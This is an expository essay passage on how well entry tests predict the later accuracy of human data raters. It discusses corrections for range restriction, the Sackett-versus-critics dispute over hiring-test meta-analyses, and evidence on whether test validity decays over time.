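If a company has kept the scores of everyone who took its test, it can estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. The usual formula goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. Psychologists call it Thorndike's Case II, after a 1949 book by Robert Thorndike. In the notation of Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, with R for the estimate, it is

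R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

where

- r is the correlation between entry score and later accuracy among the people hired,
- R is the estimated correlation among all applicants,
- S is the standard deviation of entry scores among all applicants, and
- s is the standard deviation of entry scores among the people hired.

The more a company narrows the range of scores, the larger S/s becomes and the more the formula raises the correlation. If the company hired everyone, S/s would be 1 and R would equal r.

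Suppose a company hires the top 30% of applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among those hired is 0.515 times what it was among all applicants, so S/s is 1.94. If the company finds a correlation of 0.22 among its raters, the formula gives

R = (0.22 × 1.94) / √(1 − 0.048 + 0.048 × 3.77) ≈ 0.40.

A test with a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants, the maximum for a ten-pair test in the earlier example, would therefore show a correlation of 0.22 among the raters hired. If the company hired only the top 3%, S/s would be 2.87 and the correlation among its raters would be about 0.15. Li and colleagues accepted a similar share, 2.9% of applicants.

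A ten-pair test narrows the range of scores even more than a bell curve would suggest, because everyone who passes has scored nine or ten. In the example pool, where 27% pass, the correlation between score and true accuracy among those who pass is only about 0.14. A company would need about 400 raters to have a good chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero, and most of the projects described so far had fewer than 100.

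### Indirect selection

The formula assumes direct selection, in which the company ranks applicants by test score and takes everyone above a cutoff. Many companies don't select this way. Li and colleagues also read applicants' reasons, and the InstructGPT team made its final choice subjectively. Selection is indirect when a company chooses people on something other than the test score but related to it, such as an interview or an overall impression. Le and Schmidt (2006) write in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that range restriction is almost always indirect.

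Indirect selection usually reduces the spread of test scores less than direct selection does. If a company hired the top 30% of applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlated at 0.5 with test scores, a formula in the chapter *Indirect Selection* implies that the test scores of those hired would keep about 90% of their original standard deviation. The figure would be about 52% if the company had hired the top 30% by test score.

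This can make a company choose the wrong test. Dunbar and Linn work through a case with two tests that correlate with performance at 0.50 and 0.45. The company selects on the better test and only records scores on the other. Among the top 30% on the better test, that test's correlation falls to 0.29 and the other's to 0.33. Among the top 5%, they fall to 0.21 and 0.30. A company that compared its ten-pair test with, say, a reading test it had never used for hiring might drop the ten-pair test even if that test was the better predictor, because hiring on it had lowered its correlation more.

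When selection was indirect, the Case II formula usually underestimates the true correlation. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the true correlation was 0.60 and selection was on a composite closely related to the test. The correlation among those selected was 0.41, and the Case II formula raised it only to 0.54. A formula that took the composite into account gave 0.59, but a company can't use that formula if it selected applicants on an unrecorded impression of their writing.

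Le and Schmidt tested a newer correction for such cases. It assumes that anything else the company considered is related to performance only through the ability the test measures. This assumption is false if the people reading applicants' reasons noticed conscientiousness that the score missed, and conscientious people label better. *Revisiting Case IV* objects that the assumption can't be tested, and such corrections are central to a dispute over published meta-analyses of hiring tests.

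Filters applied before the test cause a related problem. If a platform admits only workers with a 99% approval rate to the test, S describes only those workers, so the corrected correlation applies to them and not to everyone on the platform.

### Raters who quit or are removed

A company usually calculates the correlation months after hiring, when some raters have left. If they left for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, such as a new job, the company just has fewer people to study. But if the company removed them for poor labels, it has selected raters on later performance, which the Case II formula does not address.

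In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, keeping only the top half by performance reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.41, about as much as selection on the test did. But unlike selection on the test, it also flattened the line that predicts performance from the score, because the low scorers who remained had done unexpectedly well. OpenAI's summarisation team, which fired its worst labelers, would have had this problem if it had studied only those who stayed to the end.

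Pfaffel and colleagues suggest treating selection as a problem of missing data. Later accuracy is missing for everyone the company didn't hire, and a statistician can fill the gaps with several sets of plausible values, analyse each set and average the results. In their simulations, this method worked as well as Thorndike's formula for direct selection and gave more precise estimates than his formula for indirect selection. But it requires that whether a value is missing depends only on things the company has recorded, such as the entry score, and not on the missing value itself. Removing people for poor labels breaks this condition unless the company keeps a record of their accuracy up to the day they left. Keeping that record costs nothing, and deleting it when an account closes would lose the most informative cases.

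### When the correction misleads

Even if selection is purely direct and no one leaves, the Case II formula depends on two assumptions about people the company never hired. It assumes linearity, meaning each extra point on the test goes with the same gain in later accuracy across the whole scale. It also assumes equal spread, meaning later accuracy varies as much among people with high scores as among people with low ones.

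An entry test for raters could easily break the first assumption. The difference between four and seven out of ten may separate people who didn't read the answers from people who did, while the difference between nine and ten may be mostly luck. Label quality would then rise steeply with score among the rejected applicants but barely at all among those hired, and the formula would apply the weaker relationship to both groups. The corrected correlation would be too low, so the test would look less useful than it is.

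When the second assumption fails, the corrected figure tends to be too high instead. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it may vary less among the best raters than among the rest. In the studies Dunbar and Linn review, the formula usually gave too high an answer when scatter was smaller at the extremes and a company selected fewer than half of its applicants. If both assumptions fail, the error can go either way. In the simulations Dunbar and Linn describe, the flattening of the line usually mattered more, so the corrected figure was more often too low.

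Stephanie Booth-Kewley (1985), whose work Dunbar and Linn summarise, checked the correction on real data from seven US Navy technical schools. She had results for everyone who finished the courses. She kept only the top scorers, as if the Navy had admitted no one else, and used them to estimate the correlation for the full group. The corrected estimates were generally closer to the full-group correlation than the uncorrected ones, but they were often too high. Her outcome was the number of days students took to finish, which may have had an unusual distribution.

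Correcting a correlation also increases its sampling error. Dunbar and Linn calculate that when S is three times s and 100 people have been selected, the standard error roughly doubles. The company would need about 328 more people to regain the precision it had before the correction.

A correlation from a group as small as Li's is almost meaningless. If the 29 raters had shown a correlation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.49. Correcting for selection of the top 3% would raise the correlation to 0.40, but it would also widen the interval to between −0.56 and 0.85, so the data would still be compatible with a test that picks the wrong people.

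### Reading the result

A company that finds a correlation near zero among its current raters therefore has little reason to drop its test. In the example pool, the ten-pair test would show a correlation of about 0.14 at best, and in a group of 50 raters the measured correlation could easily be zero or negative. But raters who passed would average about 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for those who failed. Over 5,000 labels, that is about 200 fewer mistakes per rater. Whether this is worth the price of testing depends on how else the company could spend the money.

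The company should be just as suspicious of a high corrected figure. If it gets 0.60 for a ten-pair test after correction, it should compare that with the square root of the test's reliability, which is the highest value the test could achieve. Unless its applicants vary much more than those in the example, 0.60 is above that limit, and chance or a false assumption has probably inflated it. Even a believable figure would depend on an estimate of how well rejected applicants would have labelled. In Li's case, that means inferring the performance of 971 rejected applicants from the work of the 29 who were hired.

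## Meta-analyses of hiring tests

Psychologists who study hiring also have to infer how rejected applicants would have performed, but they have hundreds of studies rather than one group of 29 raters. In a meta-analysis, researchers gather every study they can find that correlates, say, a job knowledge test with job performance, then average the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight. Averaging cancels out much of the luck in the individual studies. But nearly all the correlations are too low, because the measures of performance are noisy and the employees studied have similar test scores. Averaging can't fix that, so meta-analysts correct the average for both problems.

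### How the corrections work

Most of these studies measure performance by a supervisor's overall rating of an employee's work, and supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite average reliabilities between raters of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. This disagreement lowers the ratings' correlation with any test, so meta-analysts correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.20/√0.60, or 0.26.

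Correcting for range restriction is harder because few studies report the spread of scores among both applicants and employees. Meta-analysts have usually averaged the ratio of the two spreads across the studies that report it, then applied that average to the rest. The size of the correction depends heavily on this ratio. The Case II formula raises a correlation of 0.26 to 0.37 if applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores, but only to 0.27 if they vary 1.06 times as much.

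The corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict performance among all applicants if the employer could measure performance without error. It does not correct for random error in the test scores, because an employer has to hire using scores that contain that error.

### The 1998 and 2022 estimates

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of meta-analyses, which had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023, gave only the corrected average validity of each test. In 2022, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens published revised averages and added the standard deviation of each test's validity across studies. The last column of the table shows the range in which the middle 80% of each test's validities should fall.

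| Test | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Standard deviation | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.57 |

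In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job. An integrity test is meant to predict dishonest or unreliable behaviour. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by set rules.

Every average in the table fell. Cognitive ability tests ranked near the top in 1998 but now rank below three tests designed around a particular job. Results also vary widely between employers who use the same kind of test. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, yet one employer in ten should expect a validity below 0.18. For work samples, the average is lower but that bottom-tenth cutoff is slightly higher, at 0.21.

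Some of this spread arises because a label such as "structured interview" covers both good and bad versions. Studies also define job performance differently and often don't explain what supervisors had to rate. An employer therefore can't assume that its own test has the average validity, even if the average is right.

### The argument that earlier corrections were too large

Some of the averages fell because researchers had newer data. Others fell because Sackett's team rejected the usual correction for range restriction.

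Researchers study hiring tests in two main ways. In a predictive study, they usually test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, they test people already in the job and compare the scores with current performance. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent.

Researchers need applicants' scores to calculate range restriction directly, and normally only predictive studies have them. Many employers in those studies used the test to decide whom to hire, which can narrow the range of scores a great deal. The employees in a concurrent study were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview and a look at their work history. According to Sackett and colleagues, different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.50. Employees' scores on the new test would then keep about 90% of applicants' spread, as in the earlier interview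 example. A correction taken from the predictive studies is far too large for such a group, but meta-analysts had been applying it to concurrent studies as well.

Sackett's team objects to using the formulas with a ratio from the wrong studies, not to the formulas themselves. Where a meta-analysis offered no sound estimate of restriction, the team made no correction and accepted that the result would probably be somewhat low.

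### The case for correcting anyway

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that range restriction among existing employees is often severe. They reanalysed Sackett's tables and concluded that the test could plausibly correlate at 0.90 with whatever an employer selects on. They also cite studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer, and say this is not extreme. With a correlation of 0.90 and a hiring rate of 30%, employees' scores would vary only about 64% as much as applicants'. Oh, Le and Roth add that the correction method Sackett's team chose made restriction look milder than it was.

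Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, explains how an employer that has never given the test can still select on ability, although a correlation of 0.90 sounds high for such an employer. Employers ask for degrees and interview applicants, and both degrees and interview impressions partly reflect ability. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. When a researcher tests the staff of an accounting firm, most people who would have scored badly may never have applied, or may have already left.

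Range restriction also varies by test. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, report that employees' scores vary roughly 90% as much as applicants' scores on personality tests, but closer to 70% as much on cognitive ability tests. Leaving both uncorrected makes ability tests look worse by comparison. They write that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. When applicants' scores are missing, they would start with the spread among applicants nationwide and reduce it, since applicants for a single job are more alike.

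This last proposal seems better than assuming no restriction, provided the reduction is large enough. According to *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024), using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools is a source of inflated validities for ability tests.

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, makes the opposite objection, calling any use of corrected validities in hiring dubious. But an employer needs to know how well a test would work among its applicants, and an uncorrected validity from its current staff doesn't measure that.

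### Sackett's answer

Sackett, Berry and colleagues favour correcting for range restriction whenever researchers have the information to do so (*A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, 2023). In a reply to Oh, Le and Roth, Sackett's team accepts that some workplaces would produce severe restriction but thinks they are too uncommon to make up most of the studies (*Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, 2023).

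Both sides cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le quote its finding that concurrent and predictive studies produce similar correlations, which suggests similar range restriction. Sackett and colleagues point out that the same sentence also reports lower correlations when the employer has used the test for hiring. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer used them to hire. This fits Sackett's argument, although the differences are modest and the studies may have differed in other ways.

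The most important data come from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), an ability test that the US Employment Service used for decades. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he combined employees from many jobs and treated their spread as that of applicants. This implied that employees in a single job varied 67% as much as applicants. Salgado and Moscoso later extracted data from hundreds of the original technical reports and got 77%. Sackett's team raises this to 86% because applicants for one job vary about 10% less than the workforce. In a newer set of GATB studies, covering about 38,000 people, the same method gives about 94%.

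These figures suggest that Hunter's correction was too large, but not that there should be no correction. The 2022 average of 0.31 for cognitive ability includes no correction for range restriction. If the spread of employees' scores is 86% of that of applicants' scores, the Case II formula would raise the average to about 0.35. If it is 70%, the figure Oh, Mendoza and Le favour, the formula would raise the average to about 0.42. Formulas for indirect selection could raise it further. Le and Schmidt cite work by Hunter and others in which the older formula seriously underestimated the GATB's validity.

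### The dispute since 2023

The newest data have lowered the estimate for cognitive ability again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled studies from this century and estimated 0.22. In an early version with 113 studies, the average before correction was 0.16. Sackett and his co-authors on that version suspected that modern jobs involve less manufacturing and more teamwork, so supervisors now reward qualities that an ability test doesn't measure. If so, the decline may matter less for preference raters, who mostly work alone on a task that requires careful reading.

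In many of the newer studies, researchers had set out to show that some other test improved on the predictions of ability tests, and critics wondered whether this biased the results. Sackett's team compared studies that found such an improvement with studies that found none or hadn't looked for one, and the validities did not differ.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, criticise the 2022 ranking because it corrects some tests for range restriction and not others. A test could rank higher just because its studies reported more information. They also object to comparing methods, such as interviews, with abilities that those methods may partly measure. In August 2025, Sackett's team argued in a rebuttal, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, that most of these complaints are unrelated to its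 rule of leaving doubtful cases uncorrected. The following month, several of the critics published a joint defence of ability tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The two sides still disagree, but Sackett's central point, that researchers shouldn't assume a ratio from one kind of study applies to all the others, is hard to rebut. His critics are right that making no correction is also an assumption, and probably a wrong one for ability tests. Someone choosing a test for raters can treat the 2022 averages as somewhat low and the 1998 averages as too high. The gap between the two sets of averages is no wider than the range of results that employers using the same kind of test should expect.

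### How rating work differs

Comparing sample answers is a kind of work sample test, and a quiz on the rating guidelines is more like a job knowledge test. Sackett and colleagues found that tests built around a particular job generally predict performance better than tests of broad traits, which is a reason to prefer both to a general reading test.

The sample comparisons may predict performance better than the 0.33 average for work samples. A mechanic's work sample might involve repairing one engine, while a supervisor's rating also covers how the mechanic treats customers and whether he turns up on time. A rater's job is mostly the task on the test, and the developer can count correct labels instead of asking a supervisor for an opinion.

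That difference in the criterion can greatly change the correlation. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) cites research on US Army recruits in which cognitive ability correlated at 0.15 with the common element in ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. The commentary also reports a meta-analysis in which reasoning tests predicted performance in work simulations much better than they predicted supervisors' ratings. A developer that measures raters' accuracy directly might therefore find a stronger relationship with test scores than most hiring studies do.

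Counts of output can also be more reliable than supervisors' ratings. Sackett and two colleagues recorded how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute in four different weeks. One week's speed correlated at 0.80 with another's, well above the usual agreement between supervisors. Under the previous section's assumptions about raters, experts would have to re-judge about 77 of a rater's labels to match the 0.60 reliability of a supervisor's rating. Re-judging 500 would give a reliability of about 0.91.

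But the Army figure probably overstates how well an entry test would predict the quality of raters' labels. The Army's research included hands-on tests in which soldiers performed assigned tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer checked each step. Most people try hard when they are watched for a short time, so these tests measured maximum performance. A rater's accuracy over three months is typical performance, which depends much more on effort. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict typical performance less well, though they note that training, leadership and workplace culture can bring it closer to maximum. A contractor who labels alone at home, for a client she has never met, may have none of these.

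Another problem is that most of these studies are concurrent, meaning that experienced employees took the test at about the same time as their supervisors rated them. A good electrician may score well on a test of electrical knowledge because she has done the job for ten years. That doesn't show that testing her before she started would have predicted how good she became. Raters usually take their test before they have learned the guidelines through practice, and Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests are generally unsuitable when people learn the necessary skills after hiring. A developer could reduce this problem by training applicants first, as OpenAI did for its summarisation project, but that makes the test more expensive.

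The guideline quiz seems an especially weak equivalent of a job knowledge test. A job knowledge test for an accountant covers things that take years to learn, while a quiz on rating guidelines may cover what an applicant read half an hour earlier and can look up again while answering. The quiz can show that an applicant understands the rules, but raters who all understand the rules may still differ widely in how well they apply them to, for example, two long answers about tax law.

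Other ways of choosing raters also have rough equivalents in hiring. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, have an average validity of only 0.19 in the 2022 estimates, and an informal look at an applicant's writing may be no better. Years of job experience have an average validity of 0.07, so requiring raters to have completed 1,000 tasks is probably a weak predictor by itself.

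The 0.42 for structured interviews comes mostly from human interviewers, so it can't simply be applied to interviews by AI. Sackett's team was still waiting for enough studies to compare automated interviews with older methods. An AI interviewer may well do as good a job, because it can ask everyone the same questions and score the answers consistently, but it could also favour fluent talkers.

### What to expect from a rater test

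When we use the hiring evidence to estimate the validity of a test for raters, we need to allow for the test's length, which affects its reliability. If we assume that a typical work sample test has a reliability of 0.75, its validity of 0.33 implies a correlation of about 0.38 between the skill it measures and later performance. For a rater test, we can multiply the correlation between skill and later accuracy by the square root of the test's reliability to get the validity we should expect.

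The table does this for the example pool of applicants from the previous section. The first column shows the results if rating work is about as hard to predict as an ordinary job. The other columns adjust for the closer match between the test and the work.

| Pairs in the test | Skill–accuracy correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
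| 50 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

For a ten-pair test, a reasonable guess at validity is about 0.2, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.35. For a test of 50 to 100 pairs, a reasonable guess is 0.4, with a plausible range of roughly 0.25 to 0.6. A guideline quiz probably belongs near the lower end of either range, depending on how much applicants have to apply the rules. These figures are for the full applicant pool, so the correlation would be lower among the raters a company hires.

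Even these wide ranges could be wrong, because they rest on an assumed spread of accuracy among applicants and an informed guess about how closely test skill matches later work. The true figure could be near zero if most applicants were about equally skilled but differed greatly in effort after hiring, or well above the range if the pool included many people who couldn't do the task at all.

A test with low validity can still be useful. In the example pool, hiring the top 30% of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.2 would give raters who are about 1.4 percentage points more accurate than raters hired at random, or about 70 fewer mistakes per rater over 5,000 labels. With a validity of 0.4, the gain would be about 2.8 points, or 140 fewer mistakes.

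## Whether test scores go on predicting performance

Each of these estimates is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a test predicts a rater's third month of work as well as her first week. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether tests for other jobs predict later performance as well as early performance. If validity decays, meaning that the correlation between test scores and performance falls over time after the test, an entry test would be less useful to a company the longer it kept its raters.

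### Correlations that weaken with time

The argument started from a pattern in repeated measurements of the same people. Their performance in one month correlates strongly with their performance in the next, but less strongly with that half a year later. The table gives an invented example for raters' accuracy, in which neighbouring months correlate at 0.90 and each further month multiplies the correlation by 0.90.

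| | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Month 2 | | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Month 3 | | | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Month 4 | | | | 0.90 |

Statisticians call this a simplex pattern. *Predictions of Academic Performance in Graduate and Professional School* (Lin and Humphreys, 1977) reports it in the grades of about 1,200 law students and 1,200 graduate students in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The best students in the first year of graduate school were often not the best in the third.

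Performance in two distant periods can also correlate weakly because the measure of performance is noisy. Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen (2005), in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency*, separated this noise from real change in a meta-analysis of job performance. After they corrected for noise, performance correlated with performance a year later at 0.67 to 0.85, depending on the job and the measure. The reliability of the measures ranged from 0.50, for objective measures in complex jobs, to 0.83, for subjective measures in simple ones. If a job had a corrected correlation of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.50, its raw one-year correlation would be only about 0.34, and noise would account for more of the shortfall from a perfect correlation than real change would.

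Sturman and colleagues also found that the correlations kept falling as the interval grew, but towards a level above zero. This suggests that part of what makes someone good at a job hardly changes. Under the rule in the table, months a year apart would correlate at 0.28. If instead half the variation in raters' accuracy never changed, and the other half changed gradually, its correlation falling by a fifth with each extra month, neighbouring months would still correlate at 0.90 but months a year apart would correlate at 0.53. An entry test that measured only the unchanging half would keep its full validity even as the correlations between months fell. A simplex pattern in performance can therefore occur whether or not the test loses validity.

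### The case for decay

In 1987 Rebecca Henry and Charles Hulin reviewed studies of skills ranging from hand–eye coordination to university work. They concluded that most correlations between test scores and performance were less stable over time than psychologists had assumed. In a well-known example from 1968, Lloyd Humphreys reported that ACT scores correlated at 0.48 with students' grades in their first semester of college, but at only 0.16 with their grades in the eighth semester.

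Henry and Hulin also relied on studies of repeated practice, in which people's early results on a task correlated less and less with their later ones. Phillip Ackerman objected in 1989 that this doesn't show whether a separate ability test also becomes less predictive, since the test may measure something that matters more with practice.

Ackerman's objection is sound for a test of reading or reasoning, but weaker for a test made of sample comparisons, because such a test is practically the first trial of the job. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) make the same point about hiring in general in *Adding a Dimension*, where they call the difference between a first trial and a job sample taken before hiring "more apparent than real". If raters' accuracy in their first week were a poor predictor of their accuracy in month four, their answers to ten similar pairs the week before they started would presumably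 be a poor predictor too.

Gerald Barrett, Michael Caldwell and Ralph Alexander had instead thought, in 1985, that validities fell largely because of range restriction and unreliable measurement. For example, if practice brings nearly everyone close to a perfect score, the differences in performance shrink and every correlation with performance falls, even if people's ranking stays the same.

Hulin and colleagues tested this explanation on 77 series of correlations from 41 articles. In 54 of the series, researchers had correlated a test or other predictor with performance on at least three later occasions. Validity fell in 44 of these, and the average drop across all 54 was 0.15 before any correction. The other 23 series correlated an early measurement with later measurements of the same thing, and the correlations fell in all 23. The team could correct for range restriction or noise in 32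 of the 54 predictor series, and the decline became larger in 27 of those. It should have become smaller if range restriction and noise had caused it.

That is a strong answer to Barrett's team on the direction of the trend, but the size of the corrected drop is doubtful. The median drop was 0.29 and the mean 0.60. One series had a corrected drop of 1.21, enough to take a correlation from 0.60 to −0.61, which suggests that the corrections were unstable. Most studies didn't report the reliability of their performance measures, so the corrections often used the correlation between neighbouring trials instead. But real changes in performance lower that correlation too, not just unreliable measurement. If people's rankings change most during early practice, this method raises the early validities too much and makes the later fall look steeper. The uncorrected figure of 0.15 seems a safer guide.

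Even that figure can't be turned into a monthly rate of decay, because the predictor studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. Many were laboratory experiments on motor skills, such as keeping a stylus on a moving target, which have little in common with comparing two essays.

One exception was undergraduate grades, which, in studies of more than 20 law schools, predicted third-year grades about as well as first-year grades. Scores on the law school admission test predicted third-year grades less well than first-year grades. Hulin and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the difference. One possibility is that four years of grades reflect work habits, which still matter after the novelty of law school wears off, while a test taken in one morning mostly reflects what someone can do when trying hard.

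Later work has mostly confirmed that decay is common. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Cory Keil and Jose Cortina found that tests of several kinds of ability predicted performance less well as time passed.

### Jobs in which validity held steady

In 1988, Frank Schmidt, John Hunter, Alice Outerbridge and Stephen Goff used workplace data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied whether people of lower ability catch up as they gain experience, measuring the performance of 1,474 people in four jobs by work samples, tests of job knowledge and supervisors' ratings. On all three measures, the gap between people of high and low ability stayed about the same, and the validity of the ability test was nearly constant up to five years of experience.

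A much larger study supports them. *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2024) reanalysed data on 10,088 people in 31 US military occupations. An extra point on the armed forces' entrance test was associated with about the same gain in job performance whether people had served for a short or a long time.

Both studies compared people at different stages of a career instead of following the same people over time. Hulin and colleagues had left such comparisons out of their meta-analysis because they can't show whether individuals change rank. But recruits take the entrance test before they serve, so if its validity decayed, people with more service should show a weaker relationship between score and performance. They didn't, and departures probably don't explain why. Losing the worst performers flattens the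 line between score and performance, as in Dunbar and Linn's simulation, so departures would make validity appear to decay.

Two limits of the military data matter more for raters. The project relied heavily on hands-on tests, which measure maximum performance, so a decline in everyday effort would not show up. It also tested people who had already finished their training, so it would have missed any fall in validity during the first weeks.

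Diana Deadrick and Robert Madigan (1990) did follow the same people, tracking the weekly output of sewing machine operators, which an employer can count directly. Output in nearby weeks correlated more strongly than output in distant weeks (the simplex pattern), but a cognitive ability test predicted output better as time went on. This is the situation Ackerman had in mind, and it means a company can't tell whether its test will go on predicting performance from changes in its workers' ranking alone.

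Kevin Murphy's theory in *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989) can reconcile many of these results. It distinguishes transition stages, when workers are learning new tasks, from stages when they do familiar work. Ability is critical in the transition stages and matters less afterwards. Laboratory experiments start with beginners, so they cover the transition and should find a decline in how well ability predicts performance. Military studies start after training, when most of the decline may be over. The results for sewing machine operators fit the theory less well. Perhaps the quicker learners needed some weeks to pull ahead.

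### Changing people or changing work

If test scores predict performance less well over time, the people may have changed since the test, or the work may now require something different. Re-testing raters with the same kind of test would help a company only in the first case.

General ability changes slowly in adults. The meta-analysis *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) estimates that scores at age 20 correlate at 0.76 with scores five years later. A reasoning test score should therefore be almost as informative after three months as when the test was taken.

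Lin and Humphreys separated the two explanations by comparing test scores with grades from earlier years. Students in their sample took the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate school, in their final year of college. If validity falls because people change, the scores should correlate best with grades from that year and worst with grades from three years earlier. Instead, they correlated better with first-year grades than with final-year grades. Later coursework seems to have depended less on whatever the GRE measures.

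When the same students began graduate school, the scores predicted their first-year grades best, then their second-year grades, then their third-year grades. Lin and Humphreys suggest that the first year in a new academic setting is more intellectually challenging than later years, much as Murphy later argued about jobs. But their results don't rule out that the students changed too. The correlation between grades and scores on a GRE test of the student's own subject fell less steeply for earlier or later grades, which may mean that students were gradually developing specialised knowledge.

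Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, had better data for this question. They had test scores from up to four consecutive years of high school and grades from all four years of college for the same students, so they could compare how well old and recent scores predicted the same year's grades. The age of the scores made only a modest difference, and year-to-year changes in what determined good grades had a much stronger effect.

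Experiments on motor skills suggest a larger role for changes in people. In a 1974 study by Randall Dunham, people took ability tests before and after practising a tracking task. The later tests predicted performance at the end of practice better than the earlier tests did, so the practice had changed people's abilities. But the later tests predicted final performance less well than the earlier tests had predicted initial performance, so changes in ability explained only part of the decline in the tests' predictive accuracy.

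An entry test for raters probably falls between these cases. Rating is mental work, like college work, but a test of sample comparisons measures a narrow skill that practice can change, as it changed the skills in Dunham's experiment. A rater who has never checked a citation can learn how in an afternoon. That might raise her score on the comparisons a lot but would hardly change her score on a general reasoning test.

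### What each kind of change does to the correlation

People can learn at different rates. Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta, in *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change* (1993), found that insurance salespeople followed different paths over time, and the same is probably true of raters. Suppose raters' true accuracy has a standard deviation of σ when they start, and their later gains or losses have a standard deviation of g and are unrelated to where they started. The test's correlation with true accuracy is then multiplied by

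σ / √(σ² + g²).

If σ is 6 percentage points, as in the earlier example pool, and g is 3 points, a ten-pair test's correlation would fall from 0.40 to 0.36. If gains varied as much as starting accuracy did, it would fall to 0.28. If the better raters also learned faster, the correlation could rise instead.

Catching up reduces the test's benefit much more than its correlation with accuracy. If every rater moves halfway towards the group's average, someone 8 points above it ends up 4 points above it. The raters' ranking doesn't change, and the test's correlation with true accuracy stays at 0.40. If experts re-judged 500 of each rater's labels, the correlation with measured accuracy would fall only from about 0.39 to 0.34, because luck would account for slightly more of the measured differences between raters. But the gap in accuracy between raters who passed and those who failed would shrink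 from about four points to two. The test would then prevent half as many mistakes, and a company that tracked only the correlation would miss most of this loss.

Practice can also change which abilities a task requires, so that some tests predict performance less well and others better. In 1963 Edwin Fleishman and Simon Rich predicted that sensitivity to one's own movements would matter more as people mastered a coordination task, and its correlation with performance rose. A rater learning a long rubric may at first depend on reading comprehension and memory. After a thousand pairs she knows the rubric, and her accuracy may depend more on patience and on noticing small errors. A reading test would then predict her accuracy less well, even if she took it again.

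If some raters lose interest and others don't, their entry scores will predict everyday accuracy less well, even if no one's ability has changed. The scores might still predict performance on a supervised test. Hulin and colleagues describe a related case in which people who know how their group is doing adjust their effort, so that those below average try harder and those above it relax. Test scores then predict differences within the group less well, but the company may lose little because the group as a whole can still outperform unselected workers. This adjustment seems unlikely to matter much for raters who work alone and never see one another's results.

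If the task itself changes, the correlation between test scores and performance should drop suddenly on a known date. Raters' accuracy before the change should also correlate less strongly with their accuracy after it, whatever the entry test measured.

| What changes | Entry score's correlation with later accuracy | What re-testing would find |
|---|---|---|
| People learn at different rates | Falls gradually, unless high scorers learn faster | A new score on the same test predicts better than the old one |
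| Practised work uses different abilities | Falls for some tests and rises for others | A new score on the same test helps little |
| Motivation | Falls as raters' effort diverges | Supervised scores hold up better than everyday accuracy |
| The task | Drops when the task changes | A test built from the new task predicts better than the old test |

These patterns overlap, since a rater can be learning and getting bored at the same time. To tell them apart, a company would need regular accuracy figures and a record of every change to its guidelines.

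### Fixed tasks and changing tasks in rating work

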